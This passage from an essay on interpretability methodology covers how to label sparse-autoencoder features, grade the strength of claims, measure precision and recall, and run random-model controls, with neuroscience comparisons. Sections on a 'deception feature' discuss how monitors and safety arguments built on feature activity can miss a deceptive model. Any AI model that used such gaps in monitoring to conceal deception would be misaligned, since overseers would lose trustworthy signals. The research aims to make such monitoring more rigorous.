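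They would probably object to the numbering, because they describe their principles as questions that researchers can take in any order and revisit. The scale above isn't strictly sequential either. A researcher can show that a unit is necessary (level 5) without knowing what operation it performs (level 4), and any of the lower claims might or might not hold in other models.

Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, a principle the scale leaves out because it starts with a unit that someone has already picked. If a computation depends on a pattern across fifty features, a claim about any one of them may fail even though the model performs the computation. They also cite work on circuits in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components carrying it out changed. A claim about other models may therefore be true of the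 algorithm but false of the unit.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its three rungs cover what goes together with what, what happens on average after an intervention, and what would have happened in one particular case under a different condition. In the paper's example, if activity in a layer predicts refusal, a researcher can claim that refusal is "decodable" there, but not that the layer computes it. If an intervention causes refusals, the researcher can claim that it does so under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

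The top rung of Joshi and colleagues' ladder includes some claims that are much harder to establish than others. A researcher can find out whether a change would have made the model refuse one particular jailbreak by rerunning the prompt with the change. Showing that no other pathway could produce refusals is much harder. The top rung also includes words like "computes", so the six-level scale separates claims about performing an operation from claims about being necessary or sufficient.

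Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies of SAEs, grade the evidence for each of four kinds of claim as weak, moderate or stronger, rather than ranking the claims themselves. Evidence for a feature's description is weak if it consists of selected examples that activate the feature. It is moderate if the description predicts activity on unseen examples, and stronger if the description also passes tests with hard negatives and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. How ambitious a claim is doesn't determine how good its evidence is, so a researcher should give both the claim's level and the tests behind it.

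One of their four kinds, control of a task, is not on the scale. Steering with a feature might make a model reliably more polite even if the model never uses that feature to be polite. The feature would then be useful for steering, but the label "politeness" would still be wrong as an account of how the model works.

### Careful verbs are not enough

Choosing verbs carefully, such as "predicts" for one kind of result and "encodes" for another, may not be enough to signal the level of a claim. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, with some human oversight, compare the strength of each claim's wording with the strength of the method behind it. They give "This feature represents the concept of deception" as an example of the strongest level of wording. In 53.5% of the claims the model could score, the wording allowed a stronger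 reading than the method supported. The rate was about the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain it.

The exact figure is uncertain. The study counted "may encode" as "encodes", and excluding purely conventional phrases lowers the rate to 47.0%. When seven language models repeated the classification, their rates ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Joshi and colleagues also stress that they measured how readers might interpret the wording, not whether the findings were correct.

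The disagreement between the models suggests that these verbs have no settled meaning. Joshi and colleagues' own materials are inconsistent about "encodes". Their instructions for the study put it on the top rung, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. They also consider "mediates" a precise word for the result of an intervention, while Krakauer and colleagues list it among the "filler" verbs that neuroscientists use when they have no account of how a circuit produces a behavior.

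Spelling out the test is safer. The checklist helps authors do this by having them record what they measured, which alternatives they haven't ruled out, what they varied, and where the claim stops applying. One of its examples limits a claim to subject-verb agreement in English in GPT-2 small and does not extend it to other languages, tasks or larger models.

### Psychological words

Words like "understanding" and "deception" cause the most trouble. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics", which Paine (2009) explains as naming parts of a program after what the programmer would like them to do. In a passage that *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) discusses, McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question. He recommended calling it "G0034" and then trying to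 convince people that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

A feature's label is based on more evidence than the names McDermott mocked, because someone (or some model) looked at the feature's activity before writing it. But readers still bring everything else they associate with the word. Labeling a feature "deception" rather than "active on text about lying" suggests a motive, a victim and a reason to worry.

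Krakauer and colleagues make a related argument about brains, using mirror neurons as their example. Like Hickok, they point out that nobody measured understanding separately, so "an interpretation is being mistaken for a result". They also object to attributing to a part what makes sense only for the whole, such as saying that a cell, rather than the monkey, understands what another monkey is doing. Philosophers call this the mereological fallacy. Krakauer has kept up the argument, and Rutt lists mirror neurons as "ground zero for multiple fallacies" in his notes to a 2026 podcast episode with him.

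Some psychological words can be applied to a part without committing the fallacy. Saying that a smoke detector detects smoke misleads nobody, because everyone agrees on how to test the claim. The mirror neuron literature had no agreed test for "understanding", and the word's definition shifted over the years. So a researcher who uses a psychological word should define it by a test that doesn't involve the unit's activity, and keep to that definition.

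Krakauer and colleagues argue that even causal experiments don't provide understanding by themselves. They cite Jonas and Kording, who applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of a chip that ran three classic video games. These methods, which included removing transistors one at a time, didn't come close to recovering the chip's known design. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that researchers should first study the behavior carefully and form hypotheses about the steps it requires. This approach worked for barn owls. A 1948 proposal described how a brain could locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear, and experimenters later found circuits in owls that largely matched it. For language models, this advice is most relevant to level 4, where a researcher needs a candidate operation before she can test it.

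### Rewriting "deception feature"

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), the standard view among philosophers is that deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief. Jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes can involve false statements without deception. A person can also deceive without saying anything false, for example by leaving something out.

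"Feature" is ambiguous too. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use it both for a pattern inside the model and for the property that the pattern stands for. The "deception" in "deception feature" could also refer either to a liar described in the text or to the model misleading its user.

Here is how the label could read at each of the first five levels, for an invented feature 4217:

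1. Feature 4217 was active on 37 of 40 passages in which a character lies. A rerun with the same passages and threshold could refute this.
2. On new text, its activity distinguishes deception from jokes, fiction without deceit, honest mistakes and discussions of honesty. The claim fails if the feature is just as active when a character is sincerely wrong.
3. The model uses this information when it answers questions about whether a character is lying. Turning the feature down should make the model miss lies while its other answers about the story stay accurate. If those get worse too, the effect may just be general damage.
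4. The feature registers a mismatch between what a character believes and what she says, and passes this on to components that predict how others will react. Suppose instead that it only tracks a suspicious tone. Then changing the tone, while keeping the beliefs and statements fixed, would change the feature and the predicted reactions.
5. The model can't deceive its users without the feature. This is false if, with the feature removed, the model still misleads users about facts that it states correctly elsewhere.

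The first four claims are about deception in a text, so evidence for them doesn't support the fifth, which is about deception by the model. Similarly, a novelist can write convincing liars without being a liar. A researcher interested in the model's own deception has to start again at level 1, with examples in which the model misleads someone.

She would also need to choose a definition of deception, because it is controversial whether language models have intentions or beliefs. Williams and colleagues discuss a weaker definition, under which a model is deceptive if it persistently gives misleading answers that users predictably misinterpret. This is easier to test, but they note that the hope of catching deception by looking inside a model depends on a richer definition, in which the model's internal states matter. Either definition can work if the researcher says which she is using.

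A vague label can also lead to a bad decision. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides dangerous capabilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third sends users with symptoms such as chest pain to emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. Someone who labeled all three "deception" and removed them would remove two safeguards.

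### The case for rough labels

All this is a lot of work for one feature, and an SAE has at least thousands. Defenders of rough labels can reasonably reply that a label is meant to be a quick way to find features worth examining, and that "deception" is much more useful for this than "G0034". If one label in three is wrong, a researcher who opens ten features loses a few minutes. If she had to establish that the model uses each feature before naming it, she might never get to the interesting ones.

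Some good research has also included loose language and unproven interpretations. Joshi and colleagues describe a paper whose wording went beyond what its method supported, but several groups independently replicated its findings. They also cite work in which concepts extracted from a model helped chess grandmasters improve. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for judging interpretability by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks. Even Leavitt and Morcos defend intuition as the starting point for research. Lamsiyah and colleagues think SAEs are most valuable when a reusable vocabulary of features helps people discover things they weren't looking for.

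This argument is right about most existing labels, because people mostly use them for browsing. It doesn't apply where a wrong label would have serious consequences. Joshi and colleagues reply to Nanda that success on a practical task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail on the real one. For example, classifiers built on SAE features have failed when the data changed.

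How strong a claim someone needs therefore depends on what she wants to do with it:

- For browsing, level 1 is enough.
- An engineer who is debugging a model that keeps switching to French needs to know whether changing a feature fixes the problem on the failing prompts, and what else it breaks. She doesn't need a general theory of the feature.
- A monitor that raises an alarm when a feature is active needs strong evidence at level 2, on the kind of text it will actually encounter, including how many cases it misses. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a classifier trained directly on the model's activity, since it may do the job better.
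- A safety argument can need much more. "The model isn't deceiving anyone, because its deception feature is inactive" assumes that the model can't deceive without the feature, which is a level 5 claim. If the tests were on last year's model, it needs level 6 as well.

The main danger is that a label made for browsing ends up in a safety argument, much as the term "grasping neurons" went from a neutral description to a claim about understanding. An easy precaution is to store the claim with the label, for example "feature 4217, 'characters lying', level 2, tested on 2,000 passages of English fiction".

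## Step two: test what the unit responds to

A level 2 claim says that a unit's activity follows a concept on inputs nobody has tried yet. Researchers often support it with a list of the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. Such a list can't rule out that the unit also responds, a little less strongly, to many other things. It also leaves out every example of the concept that failed to activate the unit. A better test has six steps:

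1. Sample inputs from the whole range of the unit's activity, including weak activations and none, and from more than one kind of text.
2. Write new examples of the concept and count how many activate the unit.
3. Do the same with hard negatives.
4. Change the wording of the examples while keeping the meaning fixed.
5. Revise the label to fit the results.
6. Test the revised label on fresh text.

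The last step is necessary because a label adjusted to fit a set of examples will fit them even if it is wrong.

### Face cells and things that aren't faces

Face cells in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex respond to faces, but also to some extent to clocks, fruit and single eyes, as Ponce, Livingstone, Kreiman and their colleagues pointed out in 2022. Neuroscientists long assumed that these cells process faces specifically, so they studied them almost entirely with pictures of faces. The responses to other objects could be noise in a face detector, or the cells could respond to visual properties that are more common in faces than in most objects.

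Vinken, Prince and colleagues tested whether face cells detect only faces in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* (2023). If they do, then whether a cell fires more for a clock than for a shoe should not predict how strongly it prefers faces. The data covered 449 recording sites and 1,379 images, 447 of faces and 932 of other objects, according to Klindt and colleagues, who later reanalyzed it.

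The method starts with an image network trained to classify objects in general, which turns each picture into a list of numbers $f$. For each recording site, the researchers look for weights $c$ that make the weighted sum

$$r = c \cdot f$$

match the site's responses to the non-face objects. They then use the same weights to predict its responses to faces. The predictions worked, even though the fit had used no face responses. A site's responses to ordinary objects predicted how face-selective it was. Color and simple shape properties did not, and *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) notes that roundness explains only a small part of face cells' responses. So "face" describes what activates these cells most, but "round thing" is no better as a description of everything else they respond to.

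Later experiments used the visual equivalent of hard negatives. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) compared face cells' responses to objects that look like faces to people and similar objects that don't. The cells' preference for the illusory faces came mainly from individual parts, such as the dark holes in a leather belt, and didn't require a face-like arrangement. Ponce and colleagues used an algorithm to generate images that strongly activated face cells, and people rated these images as not very face-like.

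*The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that in natural scenes, face cells in two monkeys also responded to the place where a body implied a face should be, even when something else was there. Revising the label to "parts that faces often have" would therefore not cover everything these cells respond to. Pictures of isolated objects couldn't have revealed those responses.

The timing of the response complicates the label further. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They fitted two sets of weights for each cell, one from its responses to objects and one from its responses to faces. The two sets should agree if the cells treat faces like any other object, and they did agree between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Then the weights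 for faces changed, and in 62% of cells in one face patch (a cluster of face cells) they clearly reversed along the main dimensions. The weights for objects stayed the same.

The later responses carried more information about whose face it was. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cells first detect a face using a general code for objects, then switch to a face-specific code to tell faces apart. This fits Vinken's finding that a cell's responses to objects predict its preference for faces, but those responses don't explain how it tells faces apart. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay argues for abandoning the strict idea that a cell has one fixed response to a given stimulus. A label for such a cell therefore has to include when it responds.

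### Weak activations and other kinds of text

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a 2021 paper by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, showed that a neuron's strongest examples can be misleading in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that most activated a neuron often seemed to share a simple theme, but the top sentences from a different collection of text could suggest a different one. Combinations of neurons produced the same illusion. The researchers attributed it partly to the geometry of BERT's internal activity and partly to the narrow range of possible English sentences that each common text collection covers. They recommended testing a label on several collections.

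A label can also fail within one collection if it describes only the strongest activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured how much a feature's examples have in common at each level of strength, without writing a label. They divided each feature's activations into ten groups by strength. Each test involved spotting an intruder that didn't activate the feature among four examples from one group that did. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

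The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time with the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.84, so a language model could take the test for many more features.

In a second version, all five examples activated the feature, but one came from a different strength group. If a feature stood for one thing that is either present or absent, strong and weak activations would look alike, and accuracy would stay near the 20% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time when it had to find an example from the weakest group among four from the strongest. In the reverse test, with one strong example among weak ones, it was right only about 13% of the time. This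 suggests that the difference isn't just one of degree, as it would be if a feature for anger were weakly active on mild irritation, because then the strong example should also have stood out. So for many features, a label based on the strongest examples won't describe the weak ones.

The intruder test shows that a feature's examples have something in common, but it doesn't identify what. Since the intruders are not chosen to resemble the examples, a high score also doesn't show that the feature distinguishes the concept from things that look like it.

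### Precision and recall

Suppose researchers run a model on 1,000,000 tokens of fiction, 1,000 of which are in passages where a character lies. Feature 4217, labeled "characters lying", is active on 5,000 tokens, but only 600 of them are in those passages.

| | In a lie | Not in a lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 600 | 4,400 | 5,000 |
| Feature inactive | 400 | 994,600 | 995,000 |
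| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences that activate the feature. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall on the concept:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{600}{1{,}000} = 60\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{600}{5{,}000} = 12\%$$

The 20 strongest activations might all be in lies, and someone who looked only at those would think the label was perfect.

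A test with equal numbers of positives and negatives also makes the feature look good. Out of 1,000 tokens in lies, it is active on 600. It is active on only 0.44% of other tokens (4,400 out of 999,000), so among 1,000 of those chosen at random it would be active on about 4. That gives

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{600 + 996}{2{,}000} \approx 80\%, \qquad \text{precision} \approx \frac{600}{604} \approx 99\%$$

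The feature is the same as before, but lies are 500 times as common in the test as in the original text, so there are far fewer chances for a false alarm. Plain accuracy on the original text doesn't help either, because a feature that was never active would get 99.9%, which is higher than this feature's 99.5%.

Hard negatives show the errors more realistically. Suppose 20,000 of the other tokens are in jokes, honest mistakes or discussions of honesty, and the feature is active on 4,000 of them, or 20%. In a test of 1,000 tokens in lies and 1,000 drawn from those 20,000, accuracy falls to 70%.

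In automated scoring, a model uses the label to tell activating excerpts from others, and these excerpts are usually chosen by the feature's activity. Suppose the label is about lies and the model recognizes lies perfectly. If the activating tokens come from the feature's whole range of activity, only 12% of them match the label. Almost none of the inactive tokens match it, so with equal numbers of each, the model's accuracy is about 56%. If the activating tokens are only the 20 strongest, accuracy is close to 100%. A published score therefore means little unless the researchers also report how they chose the examples.

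| Question | Score to use | Feature 4217 |
|---|---|---|
| If a character lies, will the feature be active? | Recall | 60% |
| If the feature is active, is a character lying? | Precision at the concept's natural frequency | 12% |
| Can the feature tell lies from random text? | Accuracy on a balanced test | 80% |
| Can it tell lies from things that resemble them? | Accuracy against hard negatives | 70% |
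| Does the label explain the feature's activity in general? | Accuracy of sorting with the label, using activations of all strengths | 56% |

Someone building a monitor needs the first two. If she raised an alarm every time feature 4217 was active, 88 out of 100 alarms would be false, and she would still miss 40% of the tokens in lies.

Precision is fairly easy to estimate by reading a random sample of the feature's activations. Recall is harder because the examples have to be found without relying on those activations. If one token in 1,000 is part of a lie, finding 100 such tokens means reading about 100,000. Researchers therefore often write the examples themselves or have a language model write them, though these may be more obvious than examples from real text.

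### Features that miss their own concept

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured something close to recall on a large scale. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on text similar to text that activated it before. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating excerpts, including the ten strongest, and had it write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity was the share of these new texts that activated it.

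They didn't include a label in the instructions. When they had included one, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general. Leaving the label out also means a low score reflects the feature rather than a bad description of it.

Researchers tested features from a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the newly generated texts, and 23 were active on at most a fifth. To check whether poor texts explained these failures, people compared some of the generated texts with the features' real examples without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, only slightly below the 83% for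 genuine activating texts.

The 6% may be too low for SAE features in general. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were rarely active and those that stopped responding when the excerpts were shortened, which removed 79% of the features they sampled. The features they kept are probably simpler than the ones they removed. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs.

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on some examples of its concept because a more specific feature is active instead. For example, a "math" feature might be inactive on text about algebra because an "algebra" feature is active. The penalty used in training SAEs encourages this. Suppose text about algebra adds one unit of activity in a "math" direction and one unit in an "algebra" direction at right angles to it. An SAE that uses a separate feature for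 each direction has two strengths of 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature whose direction lies halfway between them can reconstruct the same activity with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favors an algebra feature that includes the math part, which leaves the math feature inactive on algebra.

In this example, the language model's own activity still contains the math direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent. A safety argument based on an inactive "deception" feature has the same weakness, because a more specific feature might be active instead.

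The exceptions can be arbitrary. Kim and colleagues describe a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's label fitted its examples, so a researcher noticed the problem only when comparing the two features.

One solution is to match a concept to a group of features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for image models, using pictures whose attributes people had marked. Their method starts with the feature that best matches an attribute, then adds the one that best covers the examples the first one missed, and continues until another feature no longer improves the match. These groups consistently matched the attributes better than single features did.

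Klotz and colleagues also made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and checked whether the feature group's activity changed as expected. Larger SAEs tended to match the marked attributes better but did worse on the pairs. Having more features makes it easier to find a group that correlates with an attribute for the wrong reason, so researchers should also test groups against hard negatives.

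### Do "reasoning" features follow reasoning?

Several teams have identified "reasoning" features by comparing a model's activity on worked solutions with its activity on other text. But worked solutions also have characteristic words, such as "wait", "but" and "let". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features respond to the reasoning or to these words.

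They used 22 combinations of model, layer and set of worked solutions. For each combination, they calculated the difference between each feature's average activity on worked solutions and on general web text, then divided it by the typical spread of the feature's activity (Cohen's $d$). They kept the 100 features with the largest results.

Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of the words or phrases that most activated each feature into ordinary web text. Adding "wait" to a web page three times doesn't turn it into reasoning, so a real reasoning feature should hardly respond. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became more active, counting effects as small as $d = 0.2$. In the 14 combinations they describe in most detail, 23% to 66% of the features had a large effect ($d$ of at least 0.8).

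The researchers further tested 248 of the features that passed. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what pattern each feature followed and wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning. It also reworded the worked solutions that had activated the feature most, keeping their reasoning. A text without reasoning counted against a feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activity on the original solutions, and a reworded solution counted against it if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

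None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that introduce an explanation, such as "Let's break down", or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

Ma and colleagues suggest that SAE training itself favors features of this kind. In the simplified case they analyze, the penalty lowers each feature's strength by $\lambda/2$, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. If $\lambda/2$ is 0.2 and a typical word adds activity of 1 in a single direction, the word's feature keeps a strength of 0.8. Suppose the reasoning adds equally strong activity overall (the same sum of squares), but spread over 100 directions with 0.1 in each. All 100 fall below 0.2 and are set to zero. Real training is more complicated, and Ma and colleagues offer this as a reason to suspect the problem, not as proof.

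The experiments are good evidence that "reasoning" is the wrong label for these features. They are weaker evidence about how often the features would mislead someone in practice, because a deliberate search for counterexamples shows that a feature can fail but doesn't measure how often it does. A feature for "Let's break down" might still be a fairly precise sign of reasoning in chat transcripts. The same procedure might also find counterexamples to almost any feature, which researchers could check by running it on one whose label nobody disputes, such as a feature for Korean text. Ma and colleagues also leave open whether reasoning is spread over many features, or whether some features combine aspects of reasoning with typical words.

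The label determines what a paraphrase should keep fixed. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a word doesn't need to stay active when that word is replaced. If a feature stops activating when a paraphrase removes "Let's break down", that counts against the label "reasoning" but supports "phrases that introduce an explanation".

### Revising the label and judging the result

Feature 4217 was active on only 60% of the tokens in lies and on many tokens that weren't in lies. Broadening its label to "lies, jokes, mistakes and talk about honesty" raises precision from 12% to 92% but lowers recall from 60% to 22%, because the feature is active on only 4,600 of the 21,000 tokens that fit the new label. Broadening a label almost always raises precision, and the label "text" would have a precision of 100%.

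Suppose a closer look at the errors suggests that the feature is active when someone accuses a character of dishonesty, whether or not the character lied. This explains the missed lies, because nobody in the story had noticed them. If 5,000 tokens fit the new description and the feature is active on 4,500 of them, precision and recall are both 90%. But the researchers found this label by looking at these tokens, so they need to test it on other stories. If 90 of 100 randomly chosen activations in those stories fit the label, precision there is probably between about 84% and 96%.

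Someone also has to judge whether each example fits. Kim and colleagues compared human judgments with automated scores on 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Three researchers experienced in interpretability each spent about two hours using DECODE, a program that displays a feature's examples alongside labels from three language models. Each sorted around 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest.

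By this method, 45% to 51% of the features had labels that explained them well. Most of the others, between 7,123 and 7,613 features depending on the researcher, were "noisy", meaning that their examples had no coherent pattern. Better labels wouldn't help with these, because there is nothing consistent to describe. (Some might respond to several unrelated things, or be easier to describe by their effect on the model's output, like the "reputation" feature that Paulo and colleagues found.)

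Kim and colleagues then checked the judgments against a reference set of 233 features, which one of the team had sorted more slowly with help from Claude. Sorting by automated scores alone identified only 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% of them as well explained. The three researchers identified between 67% and 87% of them.

Across all the categories, however, each researcher's results were only slightly better than the automated ones, scoring between 0.37 and 0.41 compared with 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The features the researchers had sorted by hand scored between 0.60 and 0.65, so most of the loss came from the classifier. The estimate that about half the features are well explained is therefore rough.

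Reading a suggested label before the examples can also bias a reviewer's judgment. One of the three researchers did this, and later changed three verdicts to "well explained" after finding ways to make the labels fit. The other two formed their own ideas from the examples first, and Kim and colleagues saw no such bias in their judgments. A reviewer can guard against this bias by writing down a description of the examples before looking at the label.

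## Step three: compare with random models and repeated runs

A feature can pass the tests in step two even if the same method would produce an equally convincing feature where there is nothing to find. To check for this, researchers run the method on a system that should lack what they are looking for, such as an untrained model, and compare the results.

Saliency maps are heat maps meant to show which parts of a picture mattered most to an image network's decision. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues reset networks' weights to random values or trained the networks on pictures with shuffled labels. Many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. The maps also often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using the network at all. People find edges informative, so the maps looked sensible whether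 or not they reflected what the network was doing.

For a feature in a language model, the main controls are:

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Replaces the model's weights with random numbers | The text or the model's architecture is enough to produce the feature |
| Randomized SAE parts | Fixes some of the SAE's weights at or near random values | The SAE would score just as well without learning those weights |
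| Shuffled labels | Reassigns "lie" and "no lie" to the examples at random | A search through many features would find a match this good by luck |
| New seed | Trains the SAE again from a different random start | The feature is an accident of one training run |
| Different dictionary size | Trains an SAE with more or fewer features | The feature depends on how finely the SAE divides the model's activity |

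A real finding should weaken or disappear when the researcher randomizes the model, the SAE or the labels. Ideally, it should persist with a new seed or a different dictionary size.

### Place cells in networks that don't navigate

Neuroscientists have found cells in and around the hippocampus that seem specialized for navigation. Place cells fire when an animal is in a particular spot, head-direction cells when it faces a particular way, and border cells when it is near a wall. Many researchers think these cells form the basis of an internal map.

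In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love looked for place, head-direction and border cells in image networks, which have no navigation system. They took pictures of a virtual room from 289 positions, facing 24 directions at each. They ran the pictures through several networks, some trained to recognize objects and some with random weights, and classified the units by criteria from neuroscience. A border unit, for example, had to be sufficiently more active near one wall than in the middle of the room. Many units met the criteria for at least one cell type, even in the untrained networks, and most of these units responded to a mixture of position, direction and borders.

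Luo and colleagues also fitted decoders, which predict the viewer's position, direction and distance from the nearest wall from a weighted sum of the units' activity. The decoders did far better than guessing on positions they hadn't been fitted to, even when the networks were untrained. The researchers then removed the units that best met the criteria for each cell type and refitted the decoders. Performance barely changed, and removing the same number of random units had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the decoder did more damage. How closely a unit resembled a place cell was therefore a poor guide to how much it contributed to the decoder's predictions.

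The paper's reviewers replied that real spatial cells have properties these models lack. Many keep their spatial responses in the dark, when a network that relies on pictures would have no useful input. When a visual landmark moves, an animal's head-direction cells all shift together, including those for directions that face away from it. Many real border cells respond whichever way the animal is facing, while the network's border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle. Luo and colleagues also hadn't looked for grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points across the floor and are among the best-known spatial cells.

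The evidence for real place cells also goes beyond their responses. In 2015, de Lavilléon and colleagues stimulated a reward pathway in sleeping mice whenever a particular place cell fired. After waking, the mice headed for the spot that the cell represented.

Luo and colleagues answered that they meant their networks as a null model, a baseline that a claim about special cells should have to beat, not as a model of the brain. This is a reasonable defense of the experiment, but it doesn't support the word "superfluousness" in the title. As one reviewer pointed out, to show that real cells are mere by-products, the paper would have to show that recordings from animals look no better than the baseline, and it doesn't make that comparison. The experiment does show that the usual criteria are so easy to meet that meeting them doesn't demonstrate a role in navigation. The reviewers' objections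 are useful because they cite responses in the dark and coordinated shifts, the kind of evidence that the baseline can't match.

A cell can be useful even if its response comes from random connections. *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks* uses untrained random networks to explain real place cells. Finding a matching response in an untrained network therefore counts against the claim that learning produced the response, but it doesn't show whether anything uses it.

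### Features from untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with randomized weights. They compared trained Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with several randomized versions of each. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. As a further control, they gave the trained model new random numbers each time a word appeared, so the same word never had the same input twice.

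They had a language model label 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by how well they predicted where the features were active. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the scores with random inputs were close to chance. The two versions were easier to tell apart in small models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

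The features from random models show why they scored so well. One responded to the word "papers", and its label described how people use that word for academic work, court documents and printed materials. A random model still turns each word into a consistent pattern of activity, and an SAE can pick out that pattern. In a simplified case, suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists which words or concepts are present (mostly zeros) and $D$ contains a direction for each. Multiplying by a table of random weights $W$ gives

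$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse list $z$ stays the same. Real models also contain steps that this equation leaves out. Heap and colleagues ran toy experiments that suggest a random network might even make its input look sparser, but they did not establish which effect explains their results.

So an untrained language model isn't a system with nothing to find, since it still contains information about words. What it lacks is anything learned from text. To look for that, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

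$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is token $i$'s share of the activity. A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models it was generally lower and didn't show this rise. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

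Defenders of SAEs can therefore accept the experiment without giving up on them. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models. They criticize the use of average label scores as evidence that a model has learned something. For feature 4217, a better test would be to search an untrained model for the feature that best separates lies from hard negatives across varied wording, and see how close it comes to matching 4217.

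### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. They trained some SAEs with random, fixed feature directions in the decoder, and others with the encoder weights, which determine when each feature is active, fixed at random values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or higher. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.)

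The table gives their results for one type of SAE with 73,728 features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance measures how accurately the SAE rebuilds the model's activity. The concept test uses the single most relevant feature to classify texts by properties such as topic and sentiment, and guessing scores 0.5. The editing test checks whether one fact can be changed without changing others, for example moving Paris to Japan while keeping French as the city's language.

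| SAE | Explained variance | Concept test | Editing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated label scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, so a high score doesn't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features.

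It is generous to say that the baselines "match" the fully trained SAE. The highlighted scores come from different baselines, since the frozen decoder was the best baseline on the concept test and the soft-frozen decoder was the best on editing. Across the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the concept test and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three training runs per version.

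The soft-frozen SAE also has more room to learn than its name suggests. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction $r$ is almost at right angles to any particular meaningful direction $u$. Training can move the feature to

$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

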